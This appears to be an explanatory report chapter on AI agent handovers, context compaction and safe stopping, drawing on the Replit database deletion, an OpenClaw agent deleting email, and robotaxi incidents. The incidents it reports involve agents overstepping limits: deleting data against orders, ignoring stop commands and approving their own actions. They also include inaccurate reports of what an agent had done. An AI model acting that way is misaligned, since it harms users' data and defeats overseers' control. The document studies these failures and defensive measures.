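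Passing on everything can make outdated conclusions more harmful. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, gave small Qwen models the evidence needed to solve a task, a correct conclusion and up to 32 copies of an outdated one. With 32 copies, a model with 1.7 billion parameters did 19 points worse than with no inherited conclusions. Models with four billion or more parameters did better than with no inherited conclusions, because they could compare the two. But without the correct conclusion, all four models tested followed the outdated one in 69 to 97% of cases, even though the evidence they were given contradicted it.

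This is consistent with the strong results for full history on HSC-Bench, which used much larger models and didn't repeat an outdated conclusion dozens of times. It means that an agent that changes its conclusion should mark the old one as wrong and put the new one beside it, because a hurried successor will find the old conclusion first if the correction is 200 lines further down.

Notes can also mislead by leaving something out. KC and Budathoki found compact notes that were broadly correct but omitted the exact command or warning needed for the next step. An omission is most dangerous when the missing line is a prohibition, as it was when an agent deleted an inbox in 2026.

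### The Replit deletion: "impossible" to recover

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with the AI agent on Replit, a coding platform. On the ninth day the agent deleted the app's live database, which SaaStr reports held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had repeatedly ordered a freeze on all changes, but the platform did not enforce it.

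Lemkin had to take over from the agent and decide what could be saved. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data himself, and wrote in a post quoted by the AI Incident Database that Replit "was wrong, and the rollback did work".

SaaStr calls the agent's statement a deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollbacks, so ignorance would explain the statement just as well. Fortune (2025) leaves both possibilities open. Either way, the lesson for a successor is that the agent could know which commands it had run but had no good basis for saying what the platform had kept.

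The statement also shows that an agent's admission of failure can be as unreliable as a claim of success. The agent said that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", and an owner who believed this might have given up on the data or started rebuilding. Rebuilding can overwrite the copies needed for recovery. A successor should look for a backup or ask whoever runs the system before acting on a report that something is lost.

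Replit separated test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to the documentation and began work on a planning-only mode. The separation matters most because it prevents a similar deletion even if the agent ignores its instructions again. Lemkin told Fortune he would challenge such a statement from the agent in future.

### What to write down and what to check

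A good handover note for a coding task gives the user's goal and limits in their original wording, the changed files, the last check and its result, the failed approaches and the next step. It should separate what the agent saw from what it concluded. "The test for 2100 fails" is an observation that stays true until someone edits the code, while "the leap-year rule is the only problem" is a guess. The agent should also say where its information came from and which relevant sources it hasn't read, as in "I haven't read the backup documentation".

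The successor has to check some of the statements in the handover for itself, as a relieving officer on a ship personally checks the ship's position. How it should check a statement depends on what kind of statement it is.

| The note says | The successor should |
|---|---|
| "I changed only dates.py" | Compare the files with the last commit |
| "All tests pass" | Run the tests again on the current files |
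| "The feature works" | Try it as a user would |
| "Don't touch the invoicing code" | Obey, and ask the user if the task seems to require it |
| "That approach failed" | Accept it, unless the stated reason no longer applies |
| "The data can't be recovered" | Look for backups before rebuilding anything |
| "I sent the customer an email" | Look in the sent folder, and never test the claim by sending another |

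A successor can check its predecessor's note and still save time. All the successors in *Handoff Debt* were told to treat the predecessor's account as history and to verify important claims against the files, and those with notes still used far fewer tokens than those without. A successor that rereads every file and repeats every experiment loses that benefit. Successors should first check the claims that would do the most damage if false, particularly before a step they can't undo.

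The successor should write down the results of its checks, because it may be interrupted too. If it runs the tests and finds that 12 pass where the handover note says 11, it should correct the note before it changes any code. Otherwise the next agent won't know whether the number changed because of the new work or was wrong from the start.

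## An inbox deleted in 2026: instructions lost when an agent summarises its own history

When an agent's context window fills up mid-task, the agent usually continues from a summary of its own work. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment (work to make AI systems act as people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that her agent had lost an instruction when it summarised its work and had started deleting her email.

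### What Yue reported

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions by chat. She asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. A screenshot described by Willison (2026) shows that Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, and over the next three minutes wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent went on running commands, one of them labelled "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand.

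Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete.

Yue's own explanation is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. She had used the same routine for weeks on a small test inbox. She was not certain that this was the full explanation. According to Windows Central, she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings files, but she thought she might have missed one, which could have encouraged the agent to act. Only the summary itself could settle the question,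 but experiments show that her explanation is plausible.

### How an agent hands over to itself

Compaction works in much the same way in most harnesses:

1. The harness keeps track of how many tokens the conversation takes up. Most start compaction when it fills about 90 to 95% of the context window, as Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026).
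2. The harness sends the conversation to a model, usually the one doing the task, and requests a summary.
3. The model writes a few hundred words. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, compacted histories of 100,000 tokens, the results were on average 182 times shorter.
4. The harness replaces the old messages with the summary. Some harnesses also keep the latest messages as they were, and OpenClaw's *Compaction*, a page of its documentation, describes this arrangement.
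5. The model continues from what is now in the window. When the window fills again, the harness repeats the process, and the new summary draws on the old one.

In a job like Yue's, the user's instruction comes near the start and hundreds of emails follow it. A harness that keeps only the latest messages word for word therefore keeps some of the emails, but it keeps the instruction only if the summary includes it.

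Compaction can be riskier than a change of worker, even though the same model writes and reads the summary. A night doctor who gets an incomplete briefing can phone the day doctor, but the agent has no predecessor to ask, because the earlier history is gone from its context window. It also can't tell from the summary that a limit is missing, since a summary that leaves one out looks the same as the summary of a task that never had one.

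A harness can save the full history to a file and put the file's location in the summary. Salle and colleagues tried this, and task scores were no better than with an ordinary summary. They didn't test whether it kept rules from being lost. It would do so only if the agent opened the file, and an agent that has forgotten a prohibition doesn't know to look for it.

### Repeating the inbox job 100 times

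Wang and colleagues built a test modelled on Yue's report. They gave an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b a simulated inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The inbox came to about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the history at 100,000. After that, they urged the agent on with scripted messages such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion.

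| Stage | Sessions with at least one deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the user's rule repeated once | 13 of 100 |

The agent deleted something in two of the 25 sessions whose summary kept the rule, and in 28 of the 75 whose summary lost it. The failure Yue described can therefore readily happen, though the experiment can't show that it happened to her. The experiment used one open model, and the 100 sessions shared only 20 different summaries.

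The summariser worked from the same instructions as OpenClaw's. These include a heading for "Constraints & Preferences", but that was evidently not enough to preserve the rule.

The last row of the table gives the most reason to doubt that a reminder will fix the problem. In one session the agent wrote something that resembled an approval and then deleted an email. In another it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. This may have happened because compaction changed the task as well as dropping the rule. In a session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional email and spam. An agent given both that summary and the repeated rule has two conflicting accounts of what the user wants.

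### How many rules a summary loses

Salle and colleagues measured the loss in longer, more realistic tasks. In one of their benchmarks, ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose code it can't see. The task comes with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. After each compaction, a judge model checked which rules the summary still contained.

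On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. A rule that drops out of one summary can't return in the next unless something restates it. But part of the rise probably comes from a change in which models were being counted. With the earliest compaction setting, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times, so the late summaries come mostly from models that lose more rules.

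| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The judge seems to have erred towards leniency. A researcher checked 110 summaries by hand and disagreed with the judge 21 times. In 16 of those cases, the judge had counted a rule as present and the researcher had not.

The problem hardly showed in the task scores. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, did equally well whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. But GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on a benchmark of reproducing research papers with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction came at 260,000 tokens or later. A developer who tested one of the other two models and looked only at the finished work would conclude that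 compaction was harmless.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent. They extracted 269 instructions that were still in force when the harness compacted the history, then checked whether each one appeared in the next summary. Overall, 19% were missing, but the share depended heavily on the kind of instruction. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of instruction | Example | Missing from the next summary |
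|---|---|---|
| What to build | "Show a warning if the file is empty" | 6.2% |
| How to work | "Wait for my review after each phase" | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | "Don't touch the login code" | 36.8% |

Rules written in a settings file can also be lost if a model has to shorten the file. For *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) took 20 such files from public software projects and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 shorten them by half, using the compaction prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The instructions were to keep every safety rule word for word. After one round 53% of the rules remained, and after five rounds 10%. The researchers cut off any output that was too long before scoring it, so the model may have kept some rules that the cut then removed.

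The rate of loss differs between these studies. The summarisers that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17% of the rules on average, compared with 81% in the real coding sessions. Most of these summarisers were smaller open models, and each had to find a single rule at the start of a very long history. With histories of 10,000 tokens instead of 100,000, retention reached about 90% in one set of tests. Putting the rule near the end or repeating it also helped in most cases, though the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

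### What agents do once the rule is gone

A missing rule matters only if the agent then breaks it. Salle and colleagues couldn't show that losing a rule led agents to break it, because the agents that cheated on ProgramBench had started cheating before the first compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested this directly with seven models and nine rules. One rule forbade emailing anyone outside the company. The agent worked through a series of harmless tasks, and then the user asked it to send a contract to an outside lawyer.

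The study consisted of 1,323 episodes. No model broke a rule when it could see the full history. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of episodes. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

For five of the models, Chen used a judge model to check whether the rule had survived in the compacted history. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where it survived and in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. Agents that had never received a rule did what it would have prohibited 47% of the time, so agents that lost the rule behaved much like those that never had it.

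Violations rose most for rules specific to one company, from 0% to 50%, compared with a rise of six percentage points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn in training to refuse requests that break general norms, whether or not the context includes a rule against them. They don't learn in training that a particular company requires approval for purchases over $100. Yue's instruction was more like a company rule, since deleting old newsletters is normally helpful. An operator who tests an agent only with obviously dangerous requests would miss this weakness.

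The outcome also depended on which model wrote the summary. Chen had three models write summaries for one another, with 15 episodes for each combination:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rules in 7% of episodes when it continued from its own summary and in 53% when it continued from one by DeepSeek. Its good record therefore came largely from writing good summaries. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure. But the top row suggests that both matter, because three agents with DeepSeek's summaries had very different results. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for summaries should test the agent again, even if the agent hasn't changed.

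Shortening a history could still make agents careless in some general way. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two kinds of summary for the same simulated jobs, such as restoring a cloud service or ordering from a supplier. One kind kept the limits on what the agent could do without approval, and the other left them out.

| What the agent had in its context | Runs with an unauthorised action |
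|---|---|
| The full history | 0% |
| A summary that kept the limits | 0% |
| A summary that left out the limits | 87% |

Each row covers 100 runs by five models. Shortening the history did no harm as long as the limits stayed in. In one job, the faulty summary kept the goal of getting a service running again and the version to restore, but left out the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. The agent then carried out the change it was only supposed to prepare.

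The 87% was measured under unfavourable conditions. The researchers deliberately removed the limits, put the agent under time pressure and chose four jobs that had already produced many violations. Across all ten jobs in an earlier part of the study, the figure was 62%.

### Why prohibitions disappear first

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. This includes a feature request, because the agent can't build the feature without knowing what it is. The agent can continue without a prohibition, though not in the way the user wanted, so the summary may leave it out. Ying and colleagues similarly argue that a summary of what is done and what comes next reads as complete even if it omits what the agent must not do.

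Obeying a prohibition also leaves no record. Suppose a user tells an agent copying 1,000 customer records not to email any customers. After 600 records, a successor can count the 600 entries in the new system, but nothing in them shows that emails were prohibited. If the user gave that rule only in a chat message, the successor can find it only in the summary.

This also explains why the benchmark scores barely moved. After each compaction, the agents could reread their own files and recover most of what the summary had left out about the program, but not the three rules, which existed only in the first message. Summarisers may omit prohibitions because they aren't needed for the next step, but this is still a hypothesis. The studies show which instructions disappear, but none varied how useful a rule was for continuing the task and then measured whether the rule survived.

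Limits are probably also lost partly because they are old. Users tend to set them when they assign a task, so they come at the start of the history, and Wang and colleagues found that most summarisers were worst at keeping rules from the start. When they halved the length of the history, one summariser kept 59% of the early rules instead of 36%, but it kept no more of the rules at the end. Agents sometimes restated a rule while working, and Wang and colleagues think this helped the rule survive.

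Yue's screenshot may show the same pattern. One of the agent's commands was to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its "keep list". If the list dated from before the compaction, the agent still had its progress and had lost only the order to wait.

### Keeping the rules out of the summary

Wang and colleagues found that telling the summariser more firmly to keep the user's rules helped, but most rules were still lost. In long chats, adding such an instruction to a standard prompt raised the share of rules kept from 1.3% to 24.8% with one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another.

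Keeping the rules out of the summary works far better. The harness can store them in a separate list and add that list, word for word, after every compaction. In Chen's test, this brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. The rules took up about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token history. Agents with the list completed 99% of the permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was just somewhere in the history, so the list did not make them overcautious.

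A harness that does this must identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model to copy any lasting instructions from each user message. The model preserved over 90% of the rules and took at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens. Agents that received the copied instructions complied with 93 to 96% of the rules, compared with about 54% after ordinary compaction.

An even simpler method for many agents is to keep everything the user wrote. The tool-using sessions in that study contained about nine user messages per 100,000 tokens, and the research sessions contained one. The rest was the agent's own work and the results from its tools. Keeping those few messages in full uses few tokens unless the user pastes in long documents. In an ordinary chat, with more than 250 user messages per 100,000 tokens, keeping them all would defeat the purpose of compaction.

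Some harnesses already restore fixed instructions after compaction. Claude Code reloads most of the material it loads at the start of a session, according to Anthropic. A change to OpenClaw's code, *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, lets users choose which sections of their rules file the harness restores, such as the "Red Lines" section in its example. These settings would not have restored Yue's instruction, because she had typed it into the chat rather than the file. After the incident, her agent saved an approval rule in its memory file, which survives compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

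One weakness of protected lists is that they can miss rules phrased as facts. "The patient is allergic to penicillin", for example, means that a doctor must not prescribe certain drugs. In tests by Zerhoudi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini recognised such sentences as rules only 62% of the time. This rose to 90% when the model had to judge whether removing the sentence could make some action unsafe, but that check took nearly a second per sentence. About half of the safety statements the researchers took from American drug labels were phrased as facts, so the problem is common in at least one field where it matters.

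The list may also outgrow the space available. Zerhoudi and colleagues built a system that keeps rules and working procedures word for word and shortens everything else. When it halved the files, it kept every rule it had identified but only about half of the factual statements and preferences, while cruder methods kept roughly two thirds to three quarters. In a few files, the rules and procedures alone took up most of the space. The system then either fitted them all in or reported that it couldn't do so safely. With that check switched off, the same files seemed intact but had lost more than half of their rules on average. A harness that runs out of room for rules should therefore stop and tell the user.

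Rules can also expire, so the harness needs to record when the user lifts a limit as well as when the user sets one. The list kept by Wang and colleagues only grows. If Yue had read the suggestions and written "Go ahead", the order to wait would still have been on the list, and the agent might have refused to do what she had just approved. Coding agents that inherit an outdated ban make the same mistake.

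### Limits that don't depend on the agent's memory

An agent can break a rule even when the rule is still in its context. The inbox agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even though the user had just repeated the rule. In the first part of the study by Ying and colleagues, agents with all their limits intact still took a forbidden action in 9% of the runs where one was available. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that the model treats their written instructions as "context, not enforced configuration". To guarantee that an action is blocked, it advises them to use a hook, a small program that the harness runs before a tool call and that can block the call.

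In the same study, agents that had lost their limits took a forbidden action 55% of the time when the environment offered one, but committed no violations in 300 runs when it didn't. Similarly, an agent that can read an inbox but can't delete from it does no damage to the inbox, whatever its summary leaves out.

Yue's agent ran terminal commands, and a program with terminal access can usually delete an email in more than one way, so a hook that refuses one delete command would leave the others open. It is safer to give the agent a login that the mail service restricts to reading, and to replace it with one that has fuller access after the user has approved the list. Approval should also come through a channel that the agent can't write to, because one agent in the re-created inbox supplied its own approval.

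The drawback is that someone has to foresee which actions to block, set up the permissions, and update them when the work changes. Many instructions also have no corresponding permission. A mail service can refuse to delete a message, but no permission setting can enforce "write to my customers politely" or "check with me if anything looks odd", so the successor has to be given those instructions in words.

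Yue's test inbox could not have revealed the fault because it was too small to trigger compaction. To check whether an agent will keep to its limits, an operator should test it on a job that overflows the context window several times, or lower the threshold so that compaction happens early. The test should end with a request that one of those limits forbids, because losing a rule doesn't change the agent's behaviour until a request conflicts with that rule.

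### Passing on the limits of the mandate

A predecessor owes its successor the limits of the task as well as the work. An agent that may only make suggestions has no power to delete anything, and it can't pass on a power that it never had. But if its summary omits the order to wait, the successor will act as though someone had granted that power. For Yue's inbox, a sufficient record might have looked like this, with invented progress:

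| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Suggest which emails to archive or delete |
| Limit, in the user's words | "don't action until I tell you to" |
| Actions it covers | Archiving, deleting |
| Who can lift it | Yue |
| Lifted so far? | No |
| Progress | 300 emails read; suggestions saved in a file |

The record should quote the user's exact words because a paraphrase can change their meaning. For example, "The user wants to review deletions" might mean a review before the deletions or after them. The harness should copy the quotation from the chat, since it may no longer be in the model's context. The agent can add which actions the limit covers, but it should mark this as its own interpretation so that a successor can ask if in doubt.

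Limits that arise during the work belong in the record too. If Yue had said halfway through that messages from her bank were off limits, that instruction would need its own entry, because it isn't in the original request.

The successor also has a duty not to treat the absence of limits in a summary as permission, especially when the next step is irreversible. Before deleting the first email, it should look up the original request. If the harness hasn't kept the request, the successor should ask the user; Yue could have answered in a few seconds.

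## Cruise, 2023: stopping safely and the order to stop

Yue stopped her agent by killing its processes, and an inbox can safely be left unattended. A driverless car is harder to stop safely because it can injure someone if it moves or block an ambulance if it stands still. Robotaxis have done both in San Francisco. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. In December 2025, cars belonging to Waymo, a rival, stood in the streets during a power cut.

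### A stop that lasted a twentieth of a second

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, used the car's data to reconstruct what happened next, and Cruise (2024) filed the analysis with a California regulator.

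| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again, to pull over |
| 3.8 s | The traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers another stop |
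| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

After a collision, Cruise's software would in many cases pull the car over out of traffic and in others keep it where it was, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). The choice depended on what the car had hit, which side had taken the impact and how severe the collision seemed.

Just before the impact, the car's laser (lidar) sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and its response to a side impact was the milder one, a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software didn't register this and the car drove on. One of the car's cameras showed her legs throughout. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact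 and not continued without investigating.

The pullover was supposed to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that such a stop need not carry the lowest possible risk. The roadside is usually safer than a traffic lane, but the car has to move to reach it, and the software didn't treat that movement as a danger. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for their help.

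The car stopped the second time because a software check unrelated to pedestrians treated the mismatched wheel speeds as a malfunction. Without that check, the car might have dragged the woman for up to 100 feet. Crude checks like this can be useful for AI agents too, because they don't depend on the agent's understanding of the situation. For example, a harness could halt any agent that deletes more than 50 files in a minute, whatever reason the agent gives.

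Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems to correct how it detects and classifies collisions. The company reported that with the update, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Koopman's proposal would go further and keep a car in place after any detected collision until a person had looked at the scene. He suspects that Cruise had its cars pull over so quickly partly because the public had criticised the company when its cars stopped and blocked traffic.

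### A record that ended at the collision

Rescuers, Cruise's managers and government regulators all had to take over from the car, and most of them began with an incomplete record. The car sent the remote staff a three-second clip and then a 14-second video, both of which ended before the car pulled over. A bystander called the firefighters, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise had called them. The firefighters asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was while they freed the woman.

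The remote staff had live video and sound. One later recalled seeing the woman on the hood and hearing the bumps, and another saw the car pulling over. Yet Cruise's response team at first classed the accident as a minor collision. Shortly after midnight, the communications staff drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact. The statement was accurate for only the first two seconds, because the car moved again during the next seven. The company's crisis team learned of the dragging at 3:45 am, when an engineer examined data from the Arizona centre.

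By the time Cruise met regulators later that day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise staff tried to show regulators a full video, but the connection failed at the important moment, and the staff did not mention the dragging. The written report Cruise sent to the US road safety regulator that afternoon also left it out. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, found in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead. That November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving the regulator a false record to influence its investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

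An AI agent's log can end too early in the same way. Suppose an agent receives an order to stop, writes "stopped at record 600" and then spends ten seconds deleting temporary files. If one of those files held the list of rejected records, the agent that takes over won't find the list or any log entry explaining why it is missing. The harness should keep logging until the process has ended.

### Cars that stood still in a power cut

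On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also request confirmation before it proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

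*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 829 Waymo cars in the affected area stood still for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions between noon and 11 pm. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually continued by itself. Someone had to fetch the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

Even a short stoppage can matter if it happens in the wrong place. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked the way at the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it before more crews could get in. A third blocked a fire engine on its way to a different fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The longest call lasted 53 minutes.

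The city received most of its reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service at 5:55 pm. Waymo had stopped taking new passengers, but the cars already on the road still had to get off it. Waymo told them to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in groups. SFMTA cautions that the city's records were not designed to measure the effect of robotaxis, and that the power cut would have caused congestion even without the robotaxis.

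Some of the stopped cars were also blocking one another. In a commentary for Stanford CIS, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith observes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car separately. AI agents can get stuck in a similar way. If one agent pauses while it has a file locked, and ten others need that file, restarting those ten first will achieve nothing.

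Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had increased training for its hotline staff. But ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars caused gridlock again on 4 July and the mayor wrote that the manual overrides for police and firefighters had reportedly not worked as designed. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* adds that tow trucks removed several cars whose batteries had died in the traffic. An AI agent can likewise use up its budget while waiting, so the operator should reserve enough for it to close its files and write a note.

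In November several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, with more storms on the way, Waymo suspended all service in San Francisco from four in the morning (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). This is the easiest kind of stop, because few cars are mid-journey at that hour. Similarly, an operator who knows that a database will go offline at noon can stop giving agents new tasks at eleven.

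### When to stay and when to move

If the Cruise car had waited for remote help, as Koopman advises, it probably would not have dragged the pedestrian, but two years later cars blocked the streets because they were waiting for remote help. The two situations call for different defaults because waiting carried different risks in each.

After a collision, a car may not detect what is underneath it. Moving can cause an irreversible injury, while waiting ten seconds usually inconveniences other drivers very little. At an unlit traffic light, the car has a clear view of the junction, and crossing carefully is ordinary driving. The longer it waits, the longer the queue behind it gets. A sensible rule would keep the car still after any collision, but let it proceed carefully, or at least pull over, if nobody responds to its request for guidance at a junction.

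The rule for when a car stays put after a collision has to be simple. Cruise's software had a rule that would have kept the car in place after a frontal collision, but it failed because the software misjudged where the impact was. A rule to stay put after any impact doesn't depend on that judgement. It will sometimes leave a car in the road because of a scraped mirror, which seems acceptable as long as someone looks at the scene soon afterwards.

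For an AI agent, the equivalent of an impact is an unexpected result from a step it can't undo. If a payment request times out, the agent should make no further payments until it or a person has found out what happened. If a web page fails to load while the agent is only reading, it can try another page. In both cases, the operator should decide how long the agent will wait for a person and what it will do after that.

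A company with one agent can promise that an employee will answer the agent's questions within a minute. If the company has 800 agents and they all lose access to the same database, that employee will receive 800 questions at once. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked during smaller power cuts, so an operator can't assume that success in everyday use shows the system will work in a large outage.

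### Three ways to stop a machine

Factory engineers settled long ago on a few ways to stop a machine. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The first three columns below follow Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, and the last applies the categories to an AI agent.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards | Equivalent for an agent |
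|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncontrolled, because the power goes off at once | Off | The harness kills the process immediately |
| 1 | Under control | Off once the machine has stopped | The agent gets a fixed time to close its work, then the harness kills the process |
| 2 | Under control | On | The agent pauses but keeps its session and permissions |

Cutting the power at once is not always the safest choice. If an electromagnet is holding a steel plate in the air, a category 0 stop drops the plate, while a category 1 stop can lower it first. According to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL, the choice of category for an emergency stop depends on a risk assessment of the machine. Either type of emergency stop must override every other function in every mode.

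Category 2 stops are not allowed for emergencies. wenglor's *Stop Category* limits them to changes of operating mode, such as switching a machine from production to set-up. A machine that still has power can start again through a fault or a command from its controller. The standard doesn't govern cars, but the Cruise car's first stop resembled category 2. The car stood still with its motor and planning software active, and the software moved it a twentieth of a second later.

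Most pauses in an agent's work are also category 2 stops. An agent waiting for approval still has its passwords and tools, and only its own restraint prevents it from acting. This is convenient for routine questions, but when a person has stopped the agent because it is doing damage, the harness should at least block its tools until the person releases them.

### Stop signals and grace periods

Ordinary software has had an equivalent of category 1 for decades. To stop a program, Linux and similar operating systems first send it a termination signal. The program can respond by saving its data and closing its connections. If it is still running after a fixed time, called the grace period, the system sends a kill signal, which the program can neither delay nor ignore. The grace period is 10 seconds by default in Docker and 30 in Kubernetes, two widely used systems for running software in containers.

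The program may finish before the grace period ends, but it can't set the length of the period or extend it by reporting that it is doing important work. An operator therefore knows in advance when the program will end at the latest.

An AI agent needs some extra arrangements, because the signal goes to the harness and the model doesn't notice it. A harness might use a 30-second grace period as follows:

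1. It blocks all new tool calls at once, except those on a list of permitted closing actions.
2. It lets a tool call that is already running finish, for up to ten seconds.
3. It writes the result to the log, or writes that the result is unknown.
4. It gives the model one turn of up to 15 seconds to add a short handover note.
5. It cancels the agent's credentials and ends the process, whether or not the note is complete.

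The order matters because time may run out before the later steps are done. A missing note is a nuisance, but if a payment isn't logged, a successor may pay again.

Ending the process doesn't stop everything the agent has started. A payment request may still be pending, a helper agent may be running on another server, and an email may be scheduled for nine the next morning. These continue after the service has stopped, as the Waymo cars did after 5:55 pm. The harness should keep a list of them and cancel what it can.

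The stop command also has to reach the harness. Yue sent her orders in a chat, where the model had to interpret them like any other message. A stop button that acts on the harness works even if the model has misunderstood its task or lost its instructions. The button should be available wherever the user gives the agent its orders, which for Yue was her phone.

### What the rules for AI require

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring a category 1 stop. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Most coding and office agents fall outside this category, which includes systems that screen job applicants or help run an electricity grid. The rule was originally due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers moved to postpone it to December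 2027 for most high-risk systems.

The Act doesn't define a safe state. The Cruise and Waymo cases show why standing still isn't enough for a car, though an engineer might read the term that way. A more useful reading is a condition in which the system can be left alone without harm growing. By that test, the Waymo car in front of the ambulance was not in a safe state, although it had stopped perfectly. The article also doesn't specify the system's duties to whoever continues its work.

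OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* recommends that users should always be able to start a graceful shutdown. In its example, someone shuts down an agent that is arranging a meeting of five people and has invited only some of them. The paper suggests preparing a fallback for unfinished work like this, such as a message telling the people already invited that the meeting won't take place. This is a compensation, and it has to be ready before the stop because the agent may have no time to invent one.

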